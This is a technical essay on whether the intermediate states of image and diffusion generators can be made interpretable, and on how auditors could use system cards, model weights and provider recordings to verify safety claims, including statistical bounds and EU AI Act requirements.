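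Suppose that 50 of 1,000 held-out patients have a clinically important increase in error. At the same false positive rate, the model given only finished images identifies 40 of them and the model given trajectories identifies 41. The difference of one patient could easily be due to chance, and Raghavan and colleagues would see little reason to collect trajectories routinely. If the second model identified 48, the hospital would have a good reason to record them, provided that the improvement also appeared on other scanners, at other clinics and in each patient group.

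## Can a generator be built so that its intermediate steps are meaningful?

The methods described so far interpret the intermediate states of a generator that has already been trained. Some researchers instead decide what the intermediate states should mean, then train the generator to produce states with that meaning. In an ordinary generator, a half-finished picture is only an average of possible images, so there may be no better description of it to find.

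Researchers have tried to make the intermediate steps meaningful by basing them on a physical process, on pictures that anyone can view, or on lists of named attributes. All of these designs work to some extent on narrow kinds of image. They make some intermediate states easier to read, but they mostly don't show how the generator gets from one state to the next.

### Each step as a temperature

Pivi, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *On the Flow Matching Interpretability*, took their intermediate states from the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet. It is a square grid in which every cell has a spin of $+1$ or $-1$, and neighbouring cells with equal spins lower the total energy $H$. Once the grid has settled into equilibrium at temperature $T$, the probability of a configuration $x$ is proportional to

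$$e^{-H(x)/T}.$$

Flipping one cell that matches all four of its neighbours raises the energy by 8. At $T=5$ the flipped grid is about a fifth as likely as the original, and at $T=1$ it is 0.0003 times as likely. Hot grids therefore look like random speckle, and cold ones are nearly uniform. Large patches of matching cells appear around $T=2.27$.

Physics thus supplies the correct distribution of grids for every temperature. Pivi and colleagues simulated magnets cooling through 20 temperatures, from 5 down to 1, and ran each simulation until its energy was within 5% of the exact theoretical value. An encoder turns each grid into a latent $z$. An ordinary flow model learns to head straight for the finished image, but this one learns to head for the next temperature:

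$$v_j=\frac1{40}\sum_{k=1}^{40}\frac{z^{(k)}_{j+1}-z_j}{\beta_{j+1}-\beta_j},\qquad \beta=\frac1T .$$

Here $z_j$ is the current latent, and the $z^{(k)}_{j+1}$ come from 40 simulations that each cooled the same grid to the next temperature.

This target is also an average, and the average of 40 latents need not correspond to any valid grid. After every step, a projector therefore turns the latent back into spins. The projector is either a learned network or a few rounds of ordinary simulation. As a control, Pivi and colleagues ran 15 rounds of simulation per temperature without the flow. The table gives the average difference from the reference simulation in energy per cell, which is $-2$ in a uniform grid and about 0 in a random one:

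| Method | 32×32 grid | 48×48 | 64×64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds of simulation, no flow | 0.107 | 0.117 | 0.113 |
| Flow, then 15 rounds of simulation | 0.034 | 0.011 | 0.112 |
| Flow, then learned projector | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.036 |

The flow clearly helps on the two smaller grids. On the largest, adding it to 15 rounds of simulation made almost no difference, and only the learned projector did well. That projector also receives the temperature, so it may be doing much of the cooling itself. The existing control rules this out only for the simulation projector. One way to test the learned projector would be to keep it and replace the flow with a step that changes nothing.

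Grids can also match the average energy without being in equilibrium. The simulation projector's 48×48 grids had nearly the right energy, but their spins were scattered instead of forming the expected patches. The learned projector produced grids that looked much more realistic. It took 0.56 seconds for a cooling run on the largest grid, compared with about 35 seconds for the full simulation. Its main inaccuracy was that the energy varied somewhat too much between grids.

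The experiments cover only spin grids. To use the method on photographs, a developer would need a process that ends in the right picture and whose correct intermediate states are known. There is no such physical process for a picture of a kitchen or a portrait. The developer could invent a sequence of stages, but would then have to show that the stages help people find faults.

### Watching a maze being solved

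Medeiros (2026), in *TACIT*, chose states that people can simply look at. The model receives a 64×64-pixel picture of a maze and returns the same picture with the route drawn in red. It works directly on pixels and uses no random noise. With $t$ running from 0 at the unsolved maze $x_0$ to 1 at the solved maze $x_1$, the training input and target are

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1,\qquad v=x_1-x_0 .$$

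Medeiros trained the model on a million mazes, each with exactly one route. The sampler normally takes ten equal steps, and anyone can view the picture after each one.

The model draws the route accurately, with an average intersection over union of about 97% on 20 test mazes. Medeiros reran these mazes with 50 steps and counted how many route pixels had appeared in the intermediate pictures. None had appeared by $t=0.68$, about 25% had by $t=0.70$, and 99.6% had by $t=0.72$. The timing was the same for every maze, and the beginning, middle and end of the route appeared together. Medeiros compares this to a human "eureka" moment and concludes that the model perceives the whole solution at once and that most of the work happens in the "silent" phase, before the route appears.

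The training blend could also explain this result. In the blend, every pixel on the route fades from white to red at a constant rate, with green and blue values both equal to $1-t$. A detector that counts a pixel as red once those values fall below about 0.3 would detect nothing for most of the run, then the entire route around $t=0.7$, in every maze. The same would happen if someone solved the maze by hand and slowly faded in the drawing. Medeiros did notice faint pink along the whole route in the first three steps, when the detector still found nothing.

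The network may well have solved the maze in its first call. Each maze has only one solution, so the correct velocity at $t=0$ already contains the whole route. Later training inputs contain a faint copy of the answer, so the network only has to strengthen it. Route accuracy was almost the same with five steps (0.969) as with 100 (0.973), which also suggests that the direction hardly changes during the run.

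Anyone with the model could test this by adding the entire first velocity to the maze, $x_0+v(x_0,0)$, and checking whether the result shows the route. If it does, the network solved the maze inside its eight layers before producing any intermediate picture. It could even have traced the route from one end to the other inside those layers, because we can't infer how the network calculated the route from its appearing all at once in the pictures.

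The design also depends on each problem having one right answer. A prompt such as "a dog in a park" has many acceptable images, and training on the same kind of target would produce averages again. Medeiros tested only mazes and acknowledges that pixel measures may not fully reflect whether a solution is valid.

### Readable states and readable processes

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) makes a distinction about a text generator that also applies to the maze example. DiffusionGemma, from Google DeepMind, refines a whole block of text at once over a series of steps. Each step passes on the current choice of token at every position, along with a vector for each position that blends the candidate tokens. The paper separates variable transparency, which means understanding the snapshot at each step, from algorithmic transparency, which means being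 able to use the snapshots to reconstruct how the model reached its output.

They tested the first by limiting what information the vectors could carry. At every step, they removed the differences between all tokens with a probability below 3%, so only more likely tokens could pass on detailed information. Scores on coding, mathematics and science tests didn't fall. More than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled a token that ended up at or near the same position in the final text. This is stronger evidence than an accurate probe would be, because it shows that the model doesn't need most of the information that people can't read.

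The result matters for opaque serial depth, the measure *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) uses for how much computation a model can do in sequence between states that people can read. DiffusionGemma's maximum depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary language model if the vectors are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable. Even with readable vectors, the estimated upper limit is 23,571 sequential operations. A single call to a network can therefore involve a lot of computation that people cannot read, which is the difficulty with the first step of *TACIT*.

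The second kind of transparency was harder to achieve. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer placed before the reasoning. Partway through, the model's best guess was 9. It then filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8, which is correct if 400 is excluded. Someone who reads only the finished text would get the order of these steps wrong.

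In another example, the model had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later numbers, then replaced it, so the output never showed a digit that the calculation had needed. Saved intermediate states were useful in both cases, but the researchers still had to work out which tokens had influenced which others.

The magnet example has the same limitation, even if every grid is correct. Pivi and colleagues describe two standard ways to simulate a magnet. The Metropolis method flips single cells, while the Wolff method flips whole clusters. Both reach the same equilibrium at each temperature, so no one can tell from a set of correct equilibrium grids which method produced them, let alone what a neural network did to produce them.

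To support a claim of visible reasoning, researchers would have to change a visible state and see whether later states respond as the supposed reasoning predicts. With *TACIT*, they could pause a run at $t=0.3$, erase the faint route and draw an equally faint one that leads to a dead end. If the model strengthened the dead-end route, its later steps would be copying the earlier state, whereas restoring the correct route would involve at least some checking against the maze.

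### Routing generation through named attributes

The magnet and the maze both have a known correct answer to check against, but concept bottlenecks are meant for more general images. *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) adds a layer that has to represent attributes chosen by the developer, such as "smiling". In a diffusion model, this layer sits just after the middle of the network.

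From the network's activations $h$, the layer computes a probability $\hat c_i$ that attribute $i$ is present, along with one embedding for "present" and one for "absent". It passes on their weighted mixture:

$$w_i=\hat c_i\,w_i^{+}(h)+(1-\hat c_i)\,w_i^{-}(h).$$

A user who wants a smile sets $\hat c_i$ to 1. No list of attributes describes everything about a face, so the layer also passes on an extra embedding for whatever the list leaves out. Training adds two penalties to the generator's normal objective, one for wrong attribute predictions and one for cosine similarity between the attribute embeddings and the extra one.

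Image quality hardly changed. On small pictures of celebrities, the diffusion model's FID, which measures distance from real images (lower is better), rose from 9.1 to 9.3. To test control, Ismail and colleagues took 1,000 images that lacked an attribute, switched it on, and used a classifier to check whether it had appeared. With eight attributes, it appeared in only 13.8% of the diffusion model's images, compared with about 7% for two standard kinds of guidance.

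Ismail and colleagues treat a high probability as a sign that the attribute was important for the picture. The low success rate is a reason to doubt this, because the layer may correctly predict a smile while the rest of the network gets most of its information about the smile from elsewhere.

The layer can help with debugging. The researchers deliberately swapped the labels for Van Gogh and Thomas Kinkade in the training data, and labelled cups of water as empty. When they switched on "Kinkade", the model produced images in Van Gogh's style, which suggested the labels were wrong. But they already knew which faults to look for, and a developer could find the same mismatch by comparing ordinary prompts with finished images.

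Most of the tests used faces, birds or coloured digits. The test closest to open-ended generation used a diffusion model trained on 155 artistic styles, celebrities and fictional characters, and the paper shows examples of style changes from this model. That list is tiny compared with what users can type into an ordinary text-to-image generator.

The original method trains the generator from scratch with labelled images. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) avoids this work by adding a bottleneck to a generator that has already been trained. The bottleneck still has an unnamed channel. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025) criticize this channel in *CoCo-Bot* because users can't tell what passes through it.

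### How information gets past the names

The unnamed channel seems to carry a lot of information. When Ismail and colleagues removed it from a GAN, a type of generator that makes an image in one pass, the FID rose to 44.1 and the success rate for switching on attributes fell from 25.6% to 16.5%.

The penalty on cosine similarity doesn't stop this channel from carrying named attributes too. Suppose the named embedding is $(s,0)$ and the unnamed one is $(0,s)$, where $s$ is $+1$ for a smile and $-1$ otherwise. Their cosine similarity is always zero, yet either one reveals whether the person is smiling. If the later layers use only the unnamed embedding, changing the named one has no effect on the image.

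The named embeddings can carry extra information as well. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that training a unit to predict a concept doesn't prevent it from encoding other things. A "smile" unit might have the value 2 for smiling people with brown hair and 3 for smiling people with blond hair. Anyone who reads every positive value as a smile would always be right, but moving the unit from 2 to 3 could change the hair. Almudévar and colleagues express the missing condition as

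$$I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)=0 .$$

This means that once you know whether the concept $C_j$ is present, the unit $Z_j$ tells you nothing more about the image $X$. Their remedy is a training penalty that pulls the unit towards a fixed value for each label, such as $3$ for "present" and $-3$ for "absent". They developed it for networks that make predictions, so its effect on image quality in a generator would need to be tested separately.

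In a diffusion model, information can also bypass the whole layer. Networks of the type that Ismail and colleagues used normally have skip connections, which carry activations from early layers directly to late ones. The half-finished image also carries information from one step to the next, so a smile that had already formed could survive without the "smile" unit, even if every call to the network went through a perfect list of attributes.

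Kim and colleagues say that *CoCo-Bot* transmits all information through explicit concepts. It starts with noise in the latent space of StyleGAN2, a face-generating GAN, and repeatedly adjusts the latent to fit eight attributes. Its attribute accuracy was 75.7%, versus 74.4% for the earlier method with an unnamed channel, and its FID was nearly the same (9.74 versus 9.77). They report no sign of leakage, based on inspecting edited faces.

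Eight yes-or-no attributes allow only 256 combinations, though, and it would be very hard to reach that FID with 256 different faces, so the picture must also depend on other information. That information could come from the exact values of the attribute scores, or from the latent itself, which the network receives in full at every step.

*Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* also argues that a bottleneck inside the network suits one-pass generators better than diffusion models. Its method, CBDiffuse, builds channels for the concepts into the latent that is passed between steps. It gave better control than earlier methods on images of faces and birds. Building concepts into the latent addresses the right part of the problem, but a channel labelled "smile" could still carry information about hair colour.

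An auditor could look for such leakage by training a probe on many images with the same smile label to predict hair colour from the smile unit alone. If the probe beats chance on new images, the unit carries information beyond its label. A stricter test, following Engels and colleagues, would restrict the information passed on by replacing each named embedding with its average over many images with the same label. If the pictures then changed in ways unrelated to the labels, the embeddings had been carrying unnamed details.

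To test for a bypass, the auditor could take runs that produce smiles and set the smile attribute to "absent". If the smiles remain, the auditor can rerun the same seeds and replace the unnamed embedding, the skip connections and the half-finished image, one at a time, with those from a run without a smile. If replacing one of these components removes the smile, but replacing it with its counterpart from another smiling run doesn't, that component is probably carrying the information. If no single replacement works, the auditor should try them in combination, since any one of the components may be enough to keep the smile.

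## What evidence do audits of image generators use, and what could internal evidence add?

Swapping a network's skip connections or replacing its embeddings requires access to its weights, and most people outside the company that built a commercial generator can examine only the images it produces. Developers have full access to their own models, but the safety results they publish also come mostly from prompts and finished images.

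### What developers publish

Developers usually describe their tests in a system card or model card, a document released with a new model. For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, the company wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden images, sent them through its whole service and sorted the outcomes into three groups. These are some of the results for Sunburst, one of the two models in the release:

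| Type of prompt | Safe image | Blocked, no image shown | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence or gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

These figures describe the whole service, including a language model that checks each request before generation and a second model that checks the inputs and the finished picture. For sexual content, the low failure rate depends almost entirely on these checks. The card doesn't separate requests refused before generation from pictures blocked afterwards, so readers can't tell from it how often the generator itself produced sexual pictures.

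The reported rate of zero for extremism probably comes from very few prompts. OpenAI doesn't give the number, but 39 is the smallest number that fits all the percentages it reports for that category. With 39 prompts and no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 7.4%, with 95% confidence. The overall rate of unsafe images fell from 1.64% in the previous version to 1.09%, but OpenAI notes that the difference was not statistically significant.

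OpenAI also warns that the prompts were deliberately difficult, so 1.09% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The card contains no fairness test and no test that uses activations or intermediate images. A company may run tests that it doesn't publish.

It isn't clear that Sunburst has a trajectory to record. OpenAI (2025) described an earlier system, 4o image generation, as autoregressive, meaning that it builds its output one piece at a time, and contrasted it with the diffusion model DALL·E. The card for Images 2.5 doesn't describe the architecture. An auditor would have to find out what internal records exist before requesting any.

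Google publishes less about safety. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) gives ratings on 13 benchmarks of image quality and editing, with margins of error. For safety, it lists automated and human evaluations, attempts by specialist teams to provoke failures, assessments by people outside the development team, and a review before release. It gives no failure rates for these and refers readers to the underlying language model's card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) follow the same pattern for two larger models, Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2. None of the three cards mentions tests of internal states.

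Google DeepMind states on its product page for Nano Banana 2 that its evaluations include representation, which may mean a fairness test, but the statement includes no results. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* that Google has since moved one of its products to a newer version of the model.

Black Forest Labs publishes the weights of some of its models, so users can remove any filters around them, which makes the behaviour of the network itself more important. Black Forest Labs (2026) hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test the FLUX.2 models for child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Cinder tested early, intermediate and final checkpoints, which are versions of the weights saved during development. According to the *FLUX.2 dev* model card, outside testers tried to provoke such images with text alone, with one uploaded picture,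 and with several. The company used their findings to train the model further before release. Testing several checkpoints can show whether that training helped, but testers still judged the model by what it produced.

### What each level of access allows

An auditor can prove that a generator fails using only its finished images. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, asked Nano Banana Pro for pictures supporting 30 false claims. It produced all 30, and internal records would have added nothing to that finding. If those claims were a random sample from a larger set, we could be 95% confident that the generator would comply with at least 90% of the set.

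*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should at least let auditors query the actual system as often as they like. The results show how the system behaves in practice, whatever is inside it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors also need access to weights, activations and gradients, so that they can search for failures more effectively, study how the model works, and retrain it to see what it is still capable of. The paper also calls for access to information about training and deployment, including the developer's own test results.

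The two papers don't really conflict, because the first treats output access as a minimum and leaves open when an audit needs more. For image generators, the access an audit needs depends on the claim it tests. Finished images are enough to count how many generated lawyers look like men. But if none of the images contain nudity, an auditor can't tell from them whether the generator is unable to draw it or a filter is hiding it.

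Recordings from the provider would allow some further checks. An auditor could run the copying alarm from Wen and colleagues if the recordings included the predictions with and without the prompt. Trajectories would also allow the kind of fairness audit that Rahman and colleagues propose, and the auditor could see from saved prompts what the rewriter had changed. But an auditor can't intervene in a recording. If the map for "yellow" covers the kitchen floor, the auditor can't remove the word and run the generator again. As a compromise, the provider could run interventions that the auditor specifies and return the results.

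An auditor with the full weights can run all of these tests, including searches for inputs that bring back an erased concept and Yuan and colleagues' check for a concept added to a shared model. Anyone who gives contact details and accepts a non-commercial licence can download the weights from Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* repository. But the European Open Source AI Index found no list of training data sources and no training code for this model. An auditor can therefore measure how strongly a prompt determines the picture, but can't search the training images to confirm that the picture is a copy.

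Weights alone don't reproduce a hosted service either. The service may add a prompt rewriter and filters, or use fewer sampling steps, any of which can change the pictures customers get.

### Checking recordings from a provider

A provider could supply recordings that are incomplete, or that come from a different model or sampler, either by mistake or on purpose.

To check for missing runs, the auditor should choose the prompts and keep an independent list of every request. Each request needs a record, even if the service blocked it or the run crashed. The records should also include pictures that the service generated and discarded. If a service generates four pictures and shows only the safest, a log of displayed pictures will make its generator look safer than it is.

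The provider can make later deletions detectable by storing in each record a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the data changes) of the record before it. If a record is then removed, an auditor who received the latest hash before the deletion can detect it because the hashes no longer match. This method can't detect runs that the provider never logged, so the auditor still needs their own list of runs.

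The auditor can then check whether each record makes sense. For a flow model with the plainest sampler, every saved latent should equal the previous one minus the saved velocity multiplied by the step size. The last latent should decode to the picture that the service delivered. These checks catch missing steps and mixed-up files, but not a deliberate forgery. A forger could invent any sequence of latents that ends at the right picture, then calculate

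$$\hat v_t=\frac{x_t-x_{t-\Delta t}}{\Delta t}$$

for each step, and the record would pass.

To detect this, somebody has to run the network. Before the audit, the provider should give the auditor a hash of the weights, text encoder, decoder and sampler code. The auditor, or a third party that both sides trust, can later load the files in a secure room and confirm that they match the hash. They then give the network a saved latent with its noise level and prompt, and compare its prediction with the recorded one. Rounding differs slightly between chips, and small differences can grow over a 40-step run, so checking individual steps is better than comparing only the final pictures. The two sides should agree in advance how much difference to allow.

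The auditor can rerun a random sample of the records instead of all of them. If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are false, the chance is 26%, so a small sample can miss a few doctored records.

Even genuine recordings may not come from the model that customers use. The auditor can test this by sending prompts from ordinary accounts and asking for the seeds and records afterwards. With a deterministic sampler, the files the provider submitted should reproduce the delivered pictures, apart from rounding. If the sampler adds fresh noise, the auditor also needs a record of that noise or the seed that produced it. Without seeds, the auditor can only compare the delivered pictures statistically with those the submitted files generate, which could miss a small change. The accounts should also be hard to trace to the auditor, because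 a provider could send known auditors to a safer model.

The auditor has to repeat these checks when the service changes. In *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), OpenAI announced a version that generates images 50% faster, about eight weeks after the system card for Images 2.5. A faster sampler or a smaller network could explain the speedup, and either could change the images. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for the new version.

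### What EU law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation that covers how they trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation. The European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 count text-to-image models as general-purpose if developers used more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train them. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can ask to see the documentation. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

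Annex XI requires the documentation to include the architecture, the number of parameters, the main design choices and information about the training data, among other things. Article 55 also requires providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and document adversarial testing, which means deliberate attempts to make the model fail. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses such a risk.

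Neither these articles nor the annex specifically requires activations, attention maps or trajectories, but a provider could use them in an evaluation.

Article 92 gives the Commission broader power. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the documentation isn't enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. That seems broad enough to cover internal recordings when an investigation needs them. Article 92 gives no such access to journalists or private auditors working independently.

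### What a clean test leaves open

If an auditor generates 3,000 independent test images and finds no unsafe ones, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%, since $0.999^{3000}\approx0.05$. If the test images are representative of actual use, a million images could still include about 1,000 unsafe ones. OpenAI reports that people create 4 billion images a week with its products, and at that volume the same limit would allow about 4 million unsafe ones. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million test images with no unsafe ones.

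An internal detector can examine far more images than people can, but screening more images does not by itself reduce the uncertainty about what it misses. Suppose it screens a million images and flags 10,000. People check all the flagged images, then check a random 3,000 of the others and find nothing unsafe. The upper limit on the unsafe rate among the unflagged images is still about 0.1%, so nearly 1,000 of those 990,000 images could be unsafe.

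To tighten the limit, the auditor has to know how often the detector misses unsafe images. If it stops every run that it flags, the rate at which unsafe images reach users is

$$p_{\text{reach}}=p\times m ,$$

where $p$ is the rate of unsafe images without the detector and $m$ is the share of those images that it misses. An auditor who wants 95% confidence in the product can use a 97.5% limit for each part, to allow for the chance that either one is wrong. Finding no unsafe images in 3,000 tests then limits $p$ to about 0.12%. If the detector also caught all of 368 independent unsafe images, $m$ would be below 1%, and the combined limit would be about 12 in a million instead of 1,000.

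The right 368 images are hard to get. The clean test didn't produce any, so they have to come from another source, such as adversarial prompts or a version of the model without safeguards. Those images may be easier to detect than the rare failures in ordinary use. For example, a detector that catches every nude picture from an explicit prompt might miss nudity in the background of a beach scene. The measured value of $m$ would then be too low.

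If the service already checks finished images, the new detector also has to catch unsafe images that the existing check misses. Two detectors that each perform well can still fail on the same images. OpenAI's service showed unsafe images for 1.09% of its adversarial prompts to Sunburst, so collecting 368 such images would take about 34,000 similar prompts. Reviewers would have to search the roughly 26,000 images that the service would display. Using the detector to choose which images to review would bias the sample toward cases that it catches.

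The false positive rate must also be very low. At 4 billion images a week, a detector that wrongly stopped 0.01% of harmless runs would stop about 400,000 a week. If the operator raised the threshold to avoid this, the detector would miss more unsafe images, and the auditor would need to measure $m$ again at the new threshold.

All of this concerns the detector's error rates, so the operator doesn't need to know why it works. An accurate detector based on activations could lower the limit even if nobody understands those activations.

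### What researchers have studied

Most research on the internal workings of diffusion models has addressed questions other than auditing. Lakhani, Wu and colleagues (2025) screened 1,489 papers for their systematic review, *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability*, and included 81, of which 73 are about image generation. Of the 81 papers, 35 analyse latent spaces, a term that Lakhani and colleagues found researchers using for several things, including compressed images and internal activations. Another 16 try to trace generated images to training examples, and 14 study how an image develops from noise.

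The review's searches ended in March 2025, so it leaves out much recent work on transformer-based generators. The vast majority of the models studied were U-Nets, the older design behind Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, so an auditor can't assume that the same methods work on FLUX.2. Lakhani and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning a model to perform better can make methods for tracing its images less faithful. An auditor may therefore need to validate an explanation method again after safety training.

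In its main counts, the review groups studies by what they examine, so the counts don't show how many studies tested an auditing decision. Such a test would use generators whose faults the researchers already know. One group of auditors would get only finished images, and another would also get internal evidence. Both groups would have the same time and computing power, and the researchers would count how often each reached the right verdict. Yuan and colleagues came fairly close to this test when they compared their internal check with prompt searches on models whose added concepts they knew, although the two methods didn't have equal computing time.
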